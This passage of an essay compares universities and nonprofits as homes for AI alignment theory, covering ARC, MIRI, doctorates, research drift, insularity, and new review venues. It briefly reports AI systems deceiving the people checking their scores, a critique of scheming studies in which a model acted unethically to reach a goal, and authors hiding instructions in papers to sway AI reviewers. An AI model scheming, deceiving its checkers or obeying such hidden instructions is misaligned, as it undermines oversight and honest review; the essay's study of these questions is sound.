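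| Vanessa Kosoy | CORAL | In progress at the Technion | Yes, by her own account |

Four of the five researchers on ARC's list have doctorates, each in a different subject, and apparently none wrote a thesis mainly about alignment. They learned to do research on other problems and moved to alignment later. Hilton and Christiano also worked at OpenAI before joining ARC's present team.

The sample is tiny, and a short biography may leave out a degree. Because the sample includes only people who were hired, it can't show how many mathematicians tried to move into alignment and failed. Nor does it show that the doctorates made these researchers better. ARC may simply want people who are very good at mathematics, and such people often take doctorates. Hubinger is only one person, which is too few to judge MIRI by, and he mostly worked on subjects other than agent foundations.

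ARC's requirements suggest that a doctorate is not essential. For its stream at MATS, ARC asks for mathematics, physics or computer science at the level of a strong undergraduate at a leading university. It prefers people who can do productive research without a formal problem statement. Many people learn to do this during a doctorate, but a few learn it sooner. Westover, for example, had two papers at a theoretical computer science conference in 2025, around the time he graduated.

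### Christiano's and Neyman's doctorates

*Manipulation-resistant online learning* (Christiano, 2017) studies algorithms that learn from the feedback of many users, some of whom lie. Its example is an online marketplace that learns which merchants to recommend. When a dishonest merchant pays for good reviews, the algorithm recommends him. This meets its objective of recommending well-reviewed merchants but harms honest customers, which the designer never wanted.

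The thesis measures regret for honest users only, by comparing their losses with what they would have lost if they had all followed the best single policy. The algorithm doesn't know who is honest. In the simplest case, if each user makes *k* decisions and a fraction α of users are manipulative, the extra regret per honest user is roughly:

**√(kα)**

Suppose that α, the share of users who are manipulative, is 4 per cent. Ignoring constants, an honest user who makes 100 decisions suffers an extra loss of about 2, or 0.02 per decision. For a user who makes only one decision, the extra loss could be 0.2, which is a weak guarantee. Christiano improved on this by using a social network. If honest users have few manipulative friends, α can be replaced by the share of their friendships that are with manipulative users. If that share is 1 in 2,500, the extra loss falls to about 0.02 even for a single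 decision.

The introduction presents all this as a problem of dishonest users, and a committee of computer scientists could judge it on those terms. But an algorithm that follows what its designer measured instead of what he wanted is also a typical alignment problem, so calling the thesis unrelated to alignment would be a little misleading.

Christiano also worked more directly on alignment during his doctorate. His 2017 publications include a paper on training AI systems from human preferences and one with Benya Fallenstein on the foundations of game theory. Kumar (2016) records in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano* that the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from technology, recommended $50,000 for his project on human oversight of AI while he was still a student. Donors can therefore support alignment research during a doctorate without waiting for a department to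 approve of the subject. Christiano's later success is weak evidence of how well such grants work in general, since he was already unusually productive.

Neyman's route was quicker. He writes in *My thesis Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology explained* (2024) that he rushed to finish his doctorate in seven semesters so that he could work on alignment. Most of the thesis is about forecasting, such as how to pay several experts so that they gain nothing by colluding. He had interned at ARC in 2022, and one chapter is about a problem close to ARC's research.

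The chapter is about circuits, which take in a string of zeros and ones and return a single 0 or 1. Neyman wanted to estimate how often a circuit returns 1 by reasoning about its structure instead of running it on samples. Suppose a circuit takes three whole numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, and returns 1 if the larger of *a* and *b* equals the larger of *b* and *c*. If *b* is the largest of the three, both are *b* and the circuit returns 1. This happens about a third of the time, so the estimate is one in three. The argument also gives a reason why the circuit returns 1, but that reason doesn't apply in the rare cases where *a* and *c* are equal and both exceed *b*. ARC hopes to use the same kind of distinction between reasons to tell whether an AI system got a good score by doing its task or by deceiving the people checking.

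Neyman looked for a general method for turning arguments like this one into estimates. He wanted the estimate for a circuit to equal the average of two others, one with any chosen input fixed at 0 and one with that input fixed at 1, and to respect any proven bound. He found a fast algorithm that meets both conditions, but irrelevant arguments could easily change its estimates. He also showed that, under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can meet both conditions and always keep its estimates between 0 and 1. He left the main problem open.

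An incomplete result like this might have made a risky thesis by itself, but Neyman also had several finished results on forecasting. His adviser, Tim Roughgarden, didn't specialise in the main subject of the thesis but let him explore what he liked. Roughgarden also knew enough theoretical computer science to suggest connections Neyman would have missed. This is encouraging for students who can't find an adviser in alignment, because Roughgarden could help with the mathematics while people at ARC could help Neyman decide which questions mattered for safety.

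### Starting a doctorate in 2026

A student who starts a doctorate now will finish in about 2031 or 2032. Forecasts of when AI will automate research range from 2028 to several decades from now. The median estimate from MIRI's 2023 poll of its researchers would place the arrival of artificial general intelligence at about the time this student graduates. Kosoy expected dangerous AI much later.

The choice depends a good deal on which of them is right, and also on how much alignment work the student can do before she graduates. As a rough illustration, suppose a theorist who joins a nonprofit immediately does one unit of useful work a year. A doctoral student spends only part of her first six years on alignment, then does 1.5 units a year because she is better trained. Both stop work when AI makes human theorists unnecessary.

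| Years until human theorists are unnecessary | Nonprofit from the start | Doctorate, half the time on alignment | Doctorate, four-fifths of the time on alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 10.8 |
| 15 | 15 | 16.5 | 18.3 |
| 20 | 20 | 24 | 25.8 |

A doctorate in which the student spends half her time on alignment is worthwhile only if theorists remain useful for more than 12 years. If she spends four-fifths of her time on it, the threshold falls to about eight and a half years. If the training makes her only 20 per cent more productive, the thresholds rise to 21 and 12 years. Nobody knows the size of this benefit, and a nonprofit's staff also improve with practice. Still, the calculation suggests that a student with short timelines should care a great deal about whether her adviser will let her work on alignment from the beginning.

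The comparison probably makes the doctorate look slightly worse than it is, because students can leave early. Neyman took a year away to decide what to do after graduating, then finished fast. Someone who starts a doctorate in 2026 and becomes convinced in 2028 that time is short can apply to ARC then, with two more years of mathematical training. The comparison also assumes that a nonprofit job is available. ARC lists five researchers, and for many applicants the real alternative to a doctorate is a ten-week fellowship followed by a search for grants like Demski's.

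AI systems can now prove some research-level theorems, and this complicates the decision further. If they take over most of the proving, a student who spends six years becoming good at proofs may graduate with a skill that few employers need. Her thesis might also count for less if an examiner could get the same results from a language model in an afternoon.

Somebody would still have to decide what to prove. MATS is looking for theorists who can work on problems "where the right formalization is itself part of the work". People who can spot a bad definition could become more valuable as proofs get easier to produce. A long apprenticeship seems more likely to teach this skill than a ten-week programme in Berkeley. But students may develop their judgement partly by struggling through routine proofs, and they will now be tempted to hand those to a machine. No group of students has yet completed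 a doctorate with tools this capable, so there is no record of how they turn out.

Someone who has an offer from ARC and expects powerful AI within ten years seems to have a strong case for taking the job. A doctorate with a sympathetic adviser looks better for someone who has no offer or expects powerful AI later, particularly if she can spend her summers at a nonprofit.

### Who pays for the training

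Nonprofits rely on universities for much of their researchers' training. When Aaronson announced his grant in 2025, he also shared an ARC advertisement for graduate students and postdocs. ARC can hire someone like Winer after other institutions have supported him through five years of physics. It considers direct hires into permanent posts only if they have a legible research record, and a doctorate is the most common way to get one.

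Doctoral students teach undergraduates and do much of their advisers' research, so a department has had a return on its spending by the time they leave. Technology companies recruit from these departments on a far larger scale than alignment nonprofits do.

If fewer people took doctorates, hiring at nonprofits might not suffer for some time. The National Science Foundation's 2025 cut in graduate fellowships affected students who would mostly have finished around 2030 or 2031. Until then, nonprofits might get more applicants, since some people who can't find a funded doctoral place will look for other research jobs. ARC also needs very few people. At the rate it expects to make job offers, it would need to host only 20 to 30 visitors to find ten it wanted to hire.

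The shortage of mentors would probably be worse than the shortage of junior staff. A nonprofit can recruit from undergraduate courses, as ARC did with Westover, but someone then has to teach the recruits to do research. Most of the people at ARC who could do this have doctorates. Demski's fellows can learn a lot in ten weeks, but they would need many such programmes in a row to match his expertise.

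Donors could pay for more doctoral places, as Open Philanthropy has in Austin. A nonprofit could also give each student a second supervisor who knows the alignment problem, while a professor supervised the mathematics and the degree. ARC's mentors already spend one to three hours a week with each MATS fellow, so one of them could probably meet monthly with several doctoral students.

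## What the cases share and where they differ

Each of the seven groups in the table differs in some way from an ordinary department or nonprofit. FHI belonged to a university but came to rely mostly on donations, and Kosoy leads a nonprofit laboratory while studying for a doctorate. MIRI's row covers only its agent foundations team.

| Group | Job security | Publication pressure | Training | Legibility | Protection from disciplinary norms |
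|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | About 11 years, until its leaders lost hope | None | Workshops, no degrees | Low without long conversations | Strong while its leaders agreed |
| FHI | Contracts of two or three years | Strong at first, lighter later | A programme for young researchers | Mixed | Strong for research, weak for hiring |
| GPI | Little for staff without a post elsewhere | Strong, by choice | Workshops, help for young economists | High in philosophy and economics | Limited |
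| Kosoy's agenda | Five sources of money for two people | Some, through her doctorate | Her own doctorate, short mentorships | High for theorems, low for the alignment method | Strong, thanks to several funders |
| ARC | Depends on donors and on progress | None | Ten-week visits, no degrees | High for estimates, low for the wider plan | Strong |
| Aaronson's group | Secure for him, temporary for the rest | High for students and postdocs | Doctorates | Probably high for any theorems | Weak for junior members |
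| CHAI with BERI | Secure for professors, temporary for interns | High for students | Doctorates and internships | High for assistance games | Moderate, thanks to gifts |

### Legal form and other causes

Some of these differences follow from legal form. Only a university can award a doctorate, and only a professor with a permanent post keeps her salary if she loses every grant. Nonprofits can start work faster. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team joined researchers from Timaeus, where Murfet works, to found a nonprofit called Sequent. They thought alignment methods might not be ready in time for superintelligence, and planned to pursue several neglected approaches at once. A university would probably have taken much longer to hire a whole team.

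People without permanent posts have about the same job security at a university as at a nonprofit. A postdoc in Austin and an employee of ARC both depend on outside money, as FHI's contract researchers did.

Publication pressure depends more on the funder than on the host institution. FHI stayed at the same university, but its staff felt less pressure to publish once donors gave it money with fewer conditions.

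Leaders also influence a group's goals and how openly it works. GPI and FHI were hosted by the same faculty, but GPI aimed to publish in mainstream journals and FHI wanted ideas that could improve the world. MIRI and ARC are both nonprofits that require no papers, but MIRI kept most of its new research private from 2018, while ARC has opened one of its main problems to a public contest.

How easily outsiders can assess the work depends mainly on the kind of result. A leading logic journal published the theorem that Critch proved at a nonprofit, while Thornley's full shutdown proposal was still in working papers when GPI closed. Kosoy's theorems have passed review, but her alignment method has appeared mostly on forums. ARC can show outsiders some of its progress because it has a numerical target.

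Seven cases are too few to separate these causes properly. Open Philanthropy funded at least four of the groups, and the same people appear in several cases. Christiano was once Aaronson's student, reviewed MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy, and founded ARC.

### How to recognise drift

Researchers rarely announce that they have drifted away from alignment, so an outsider has to look for signs in what they publish. Their later papers may stop mentioning the alignment question, or may all appear in one field's venues. They may also choose each new problem from the open questions in their previous paper, rather than because solving it would make an AI system safer.

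These signs can mislead. Kosoy's papers on sequence prediction show two of them, but she had explained in advance why her agenda needed such results. Christiano's thesis framed a typical alignment problem as a problem of dishonest reviews, but he later founded ARC. It therefore helps to check whether a researcher said in advance what a result was for and later used it for that purpose.

A paper can also keep using a fashionable term when it no longer addresses the question behind it. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes something similar in interpretability. Language researchers who had studied the insides of neural networks for years began to call their work "mechanistic", partly because of the funding and community that had formed around the term.

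The best evidence that academic incentives cause drift is Sandberg's admission that a fair number of FHI's early papers may have served its grants more than its own aims. He was there, and the admission reflects badly on FHI. However, Thornley published on shutdown in a philosophy journal without disguising the subject, and CHAI's researchers have worked on assistance games for years. These cases may make departments look better than they are, because a professor who abandoned alignment early would probably not appear in any list of alignment theorists.

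Nobody seems to have measured drift directly. The Alignment Project's 60 grants would make a good sample. Someone could record what each grantee promised, then wait five years and ask alignment researchers whether the resulting papers addressed it. The 41 shortlisted applicants who did not receive grants would provide a rough comparison.

In the replies to *The role of academia in AI Safety*, the post's author accepts that academics will drift a little by sometimes pursuing an imperfect measure of progress, but thinks this would be better than being unable to measure much progress at all. The author also expects universities to keep advancing even with many mediocre people in them. The author thinks the good work outside universities has come from a few exceptional people, and that adding many more people there would produce a lot of nonsense.

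Steven, the commenter who doubted the value of endowed chairs, isn't convinced that universities are better even at well-defined problems. He points out that Chris Olah and his collaborators at AI companies made a disproportionate share of the progress in mechanistic interpretability. The author replies that SHAP and LIME, two well-known methods for explaining a model's predictions, came from universities. Both examples involve experimental work with a fairly clear task, so they are weak evidence about theoretical work.

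Drift is also more likely if nobody nearby would notice it. A commenter on *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, thought that most academic safety researchers have advisers with little of value to say about safety. This is one person's impression, but it fits the shortage of advisers in alignment theory.

### The evidence of insularity

In late 2025, Transformer described a community whose members often live near one another in London or the San Francisco Bay Area. Researchers at nonprofits have friends, partners and former colleagues at the AI companies and among the funders. The article mainly warns that a few ideas can dominate such a community without enough scrutiny.

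The community's own institutions can also be hard to enter. According to Transformer, working on alignment professionally is not enough to join the Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong. Newcomers first have to earn existing members' trust, for instance by posting a lot of good work on LessWrong.

In the LessWrong post *Publish or perish*, Krueger (2023) urged safety researchers to publish in academic venues. The people he asked gave three reasons for not doing so. They already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and they were busy with other things and nobody wanted to. The last two are practical obstacles, unlike Soares's argument that no AI venue would accept a paper whose main result was less confusion.

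Krueger also offered an explanation he called cynical. If a researcher doesn't publish, people who want to work on her subject have to come to her, and someone more skilled is less likely to show that her work is wrong or obsolete. One commenter objected that anyone can read a forum post for free. Another thought it more likely that people exaggerate how much effort academic papers take because writing them is boring and frustrating. In the discussion, Krueger said he was describing an effect of not publishing and was not accusing anyone of bad motives.

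The best-documented complaint about duplicated work comes from interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that language researchers were analysing neural networks by 2016 and had a popular workshop on the subject in 2018. Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for work on image models, and first used it publicly in 2020. His approach was new in that field, but when he and others turned to language models, they did not engage with the people already studying them, and some later work rediscovered earlier methods and findings.

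One good example is the probe, a simple model used to predict some property, such as a word's grammatical role, from a network's internal activity. Language researchers had found that badly designed experiments could make probes appear to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. Saphra and Wiegreffe think several newer methods have inherited problems from older methods such as probes. Popular guides for newcomers often begin their reading lists in 2021 or 2022, after much of this work had appeared.

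The newcomers did make discoveries of their own, such as induction heads, which are components that work together to help a model continue a repeated pattern. These excited the older community. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, records the complaint about rediscovery and the newcomers' reply that their more detailed explanations gave deeper insight. By then the two groups' methods overlapped a good deal.

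### Lessons from the study of apes

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute make a different criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They review studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that people don't want it to have, and compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and she signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Researchers collected anecdotes like this without checking how often such combinations would occur by chance. Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, then documented every interaction between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers were unknowingly prompting the right signs. One of Nim's "sentences" had 16 signs but only repeated a request for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed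 after Terrace published these results.

Summerfield and colleagues think research on scheming has similar faults. It often relies on striking examples and lacks proper control conditions. In one experiment, researchers told a model to achieve its goal at all costs, then treated it as scheming when it sometimes acted unethically to do so. Most of the papers also come from a small, close-knit group who already expect very powerful AI soon. Summerfield and colleagues want stronger evidence because they take seriously the danger that AI systems might scheme.

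This history does not show that universities prevent insularity. Terrace had hoped Nim would be his interpreter in the African jungle, and the Harvard psychologist Roger Brown compared the early findings to a distress signal from outer space. But Terrace, a university researcher, later exposed the mistake, even though doing so undermined his own project.

Both the interpretability dispute and the scheming studies concern experiments, so their lessons for theory are limited. A mathematician's hopes can't make an invalid proof valid in the way that a trainer's cues can make an ape seem to talk. But Summerfield and colleagues suggest that the most important failing was not defining clearly what would count as success, and theorists can make that mistake too. ARC, for instance, has no formal definition of a "mechanistic" estimate.

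Theorists can also duplicate earlier work. The rejected paper on functional decision theory did not discuss similar theories by Fisher and Gauthier. A commenter on Krueger's post complained that people on LessWrong were discussing "semiotic physics" as if the idea were new. The commenter understood the term to mean using complex dynamics to study language models. They did not name any earlier work, so the complaint is hard to check.

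### Forums and conferences as reviewers

Several people replied to Krueger that forums already do the job better. One had moved from neuroscience to publishing on LessWrong and called the wait for peer review "an insane slowdown". This commenter argued that experts discuss journal articles in private but discuss forum posts in public, where everyone can learn from the discussion. Another commenter, who uses neuroscience in alignment research, sometimes reads a published paper closely and contacts its author. Some authors have told him that he may be the first person besides their collaborators and referees to have read the paper in detail.

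Forums have produced some excellent reviews of alignment theory, including Vaintrob's comment on ARC and Demski's exchange with MacAskill, but attention there is very uneven. *An alignment journal: features and policies*, by the managing editors of a new journal, argues that online work often gets no deep expert review unless it is extremely popular. Hilton's remark that careful outside feedback on ARC's agenda was very rare supports this claim.

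Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to review papers, which he considers an extremely long time at the frontier of AI. AAAI, a large academic AI conference, had a separate call for alignment papers for its 2026 meeting, with 14 weeks between the full-paper deadline and final decisions. The delay matters less to most theorists, since a theorem doesn't go out of date when a company releases a new model.

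The quality of the reviews may be a more serious problem. Reviewers are overworked and unpaid, and according to Transformer, they increasingly use ChatGPT to write their reviews. The organisers of ICML, a leading machine learning conference, have condemned this and forbidden authors to hide instructions in their papers that would sway an AI reviewer. In *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era*, Raffel worries about software that can produce mediocre papers with almost no human effort.

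Academic fields can be insular as well. Saphra found that over three times as many ICML 2020 papers cited the main computer vision conference as cited any of the main language conferences. Many academics were also slow to consider alignment. She told Transformer that they regarded its supporters with the suspicion people feel towards someone trying to convert them to a religion.

The main disagreement in the comments on Krueger's post is about what researchers lose by publishing. The commenter with the neuroscience background estimated that, for some people, getting work into machine learning conferences would halve their actual progress, or reduce it further if it caused drift by changing which questions they chose. Another commenter, almost certainly David Manheim of ALTER, replied that a researcher who considers only what she herself gains and loses will publish too little, because most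 of the benefit goes to other people. He added that researchers can easily believe they are making progress when a referee would quickly point out that somebody had already done the work.

Neither Manheim's argument nor the worry about lost time rested on data. Manheim's argument seems stronger for a finished theorem, which a specialist can compare with earlier results fairly quickly. The worry about lost time is stronger for a programme whose main definitions are still changing.

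### Preprints, co-authors and conferences

The easiest remedy is to post work on arXiv, a website where researchers share papers before or without peer review. Its moderators have rejected some forum posts that people had only reformatted. Commenters disagreed about how common this was, and one pointed to papers from the alignment community that arXiv had accepted with quite basic formatting. A commenter who may have been Manheim had helped turn two bodies of forum work into preprints, one of them about MIRI's agent foundations programme. Both needed substantial rewriting and expansion, but he thought the effort was clearly worthwhile. Academics can find and cite a preprint more easily than a forum post, though it need not be peer reviewed.

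Working with an academic has succeeded at least once, when Levinstein and Soares published their paper on functional decision theory in a leading philosophy journal. Established theory conferences have also accepted work on logical induction and infra-Bayesianism. In those cases MIRI's staff and Kosoy presented their results as answers to questions the field already recognised, and these venues are less useful to someone whose question is new.

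The ILIAD conference series has tried to fill this gap. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025) reported in *Proceedings of ILIAD* that the first issue had nine workshop papers, and they invited submissions for a second. The second issue accompanied ODYSSEY, held in Berkeley in August 2025. *Announcing ILIAD2* described ODYSSEY as a mathematically focused alignment conference of more than 100 people.

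The organisers offered reviewers $200 for a useful report and $400 for an excellent one. One reviewer of each accepted paper could earn another $100 by writing a "reviewer abstract", a public summary of its strengths and weaknesses. The total came to about $850 per paper. The initial reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to respond after the conference. The organisers had expected authors and reviewers to argue over the abstracts, but this rarely happened.

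Three of these abstracts are public, and two concern familiar questions. One paper examined when very wide random networks behave like random functions, and used the answer to propose a version of ARC's no-coincidence conjecture for neural networks. An anonymous reviewer called the mathematical result useful, but "a fairly straightforward extension of known results". A reader who knew only ARC's work on the subject might have missed the connection to earlier research.

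In the other, Demski tried to define a fair decision problem. He had admitted that the original paper on functional decision theory failed to do this. Roughly, a problem is unfair if it penalises a way of deciding for anything except the decisions it produces. He also proved conditions under which an agent using a related theory, updateless decision theory, would not want to modify itself. The reviewer, Daniel Alexander Herrmann, thought the definition could be useful well beyond this theory. But he warned that the theorems rely on strong assumptions, and that the framework suits theories like Demski's better than their rivals. Schwarz made similar criticisms of the earlier paper, but Herrmann's appear alongside the work itself.

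Writing for the conference may have helped the research as well. In *Research reflections*, the author, almost certainly Demski, says that writing his ILIAD paper unexpectedly brought several ideas together. Some of Garrabrant's earlier work, which he had admired from a distance, became urgently interesting to him. He still thought the paper left much to be desired.

### A journal for alignment

In early 2026, MacKinlay and Riedel's *An alignment journal: coming soon* announced a peer-reviewed journal for foundational alignment research. By September, *The Alignment Journal* was taking submissions by invitation, with open submissions planned for October, so it is too early to judge its effect.

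The journal's editors want claims that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. These can be theorems, formal frameworks or conceptual arguments "precise enough to be wrong". The editors also want more negative results, including attempts at formalisation that failed for a reason the authors can explain. MIRI's abandoned private project might have produced such a paper if its researchers had worked out why it failed. Work with only a token connection to the subject does not qualify, which should discourage researchers from relabelling other work to fit.

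The editors hope eventually to publish papers within about a month of submission. Under one provisional scheme, a reviewer of a 20-page paper would earn $600 for an ordinary report within three weeks, or $1,500, including a bonus for the reviewer abstract, for an excellent report within two weeks. Payment may attract specialists with no prior interest in alignment. The editors acknowledge that it could also look like another way for researchers to pocket charitable money, and that some government employees and foreign students could not accept it.

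The journal could reproduce some of the insularity it is meant to reduce. Kosoy and Murfet are senior editors, Christiano is an adviser, and the parent organisation also runs the PIBBSS fellowship. But the senior editors include professors at MIT, Stanford and University College London, and the journal plans to recruit reviewers from neighbouring fields. One reader of the first announcement said it seemed to address LessWrong users instead of the wider research community. A founder replied that this was just how they tended to talk, and they would work on it.

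Some theory may still have no obvious home. A commenter asked whether the journal would take very speculative philosophy, which they admitted reviewers would find hard to judge. The founders called the scope a big question. Under its published rules, the journal welcomes moral philosophy and decision theory, but the editors will reject without review any essay about research agendas that lacks a strong technical or conceptual contribution. Decision theorists now have another option in the *Journal of Mathematical Philosophy*, whose launch LMU Munich announced in August 2026. It covers decision theory and the philosophy of AI, and charges authors nothing.

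An assistant professor would take a risk by sending her best theorem to the alignment journal, because her tenure committee may never have heard of the journal and she could not publish the same paper elsewhere. She could reduce the risk by first publishing a shorter version at a conference in her own field. The journal will consider papers that substantially extend earlier conference work, but adding omitted proofs is not enough.
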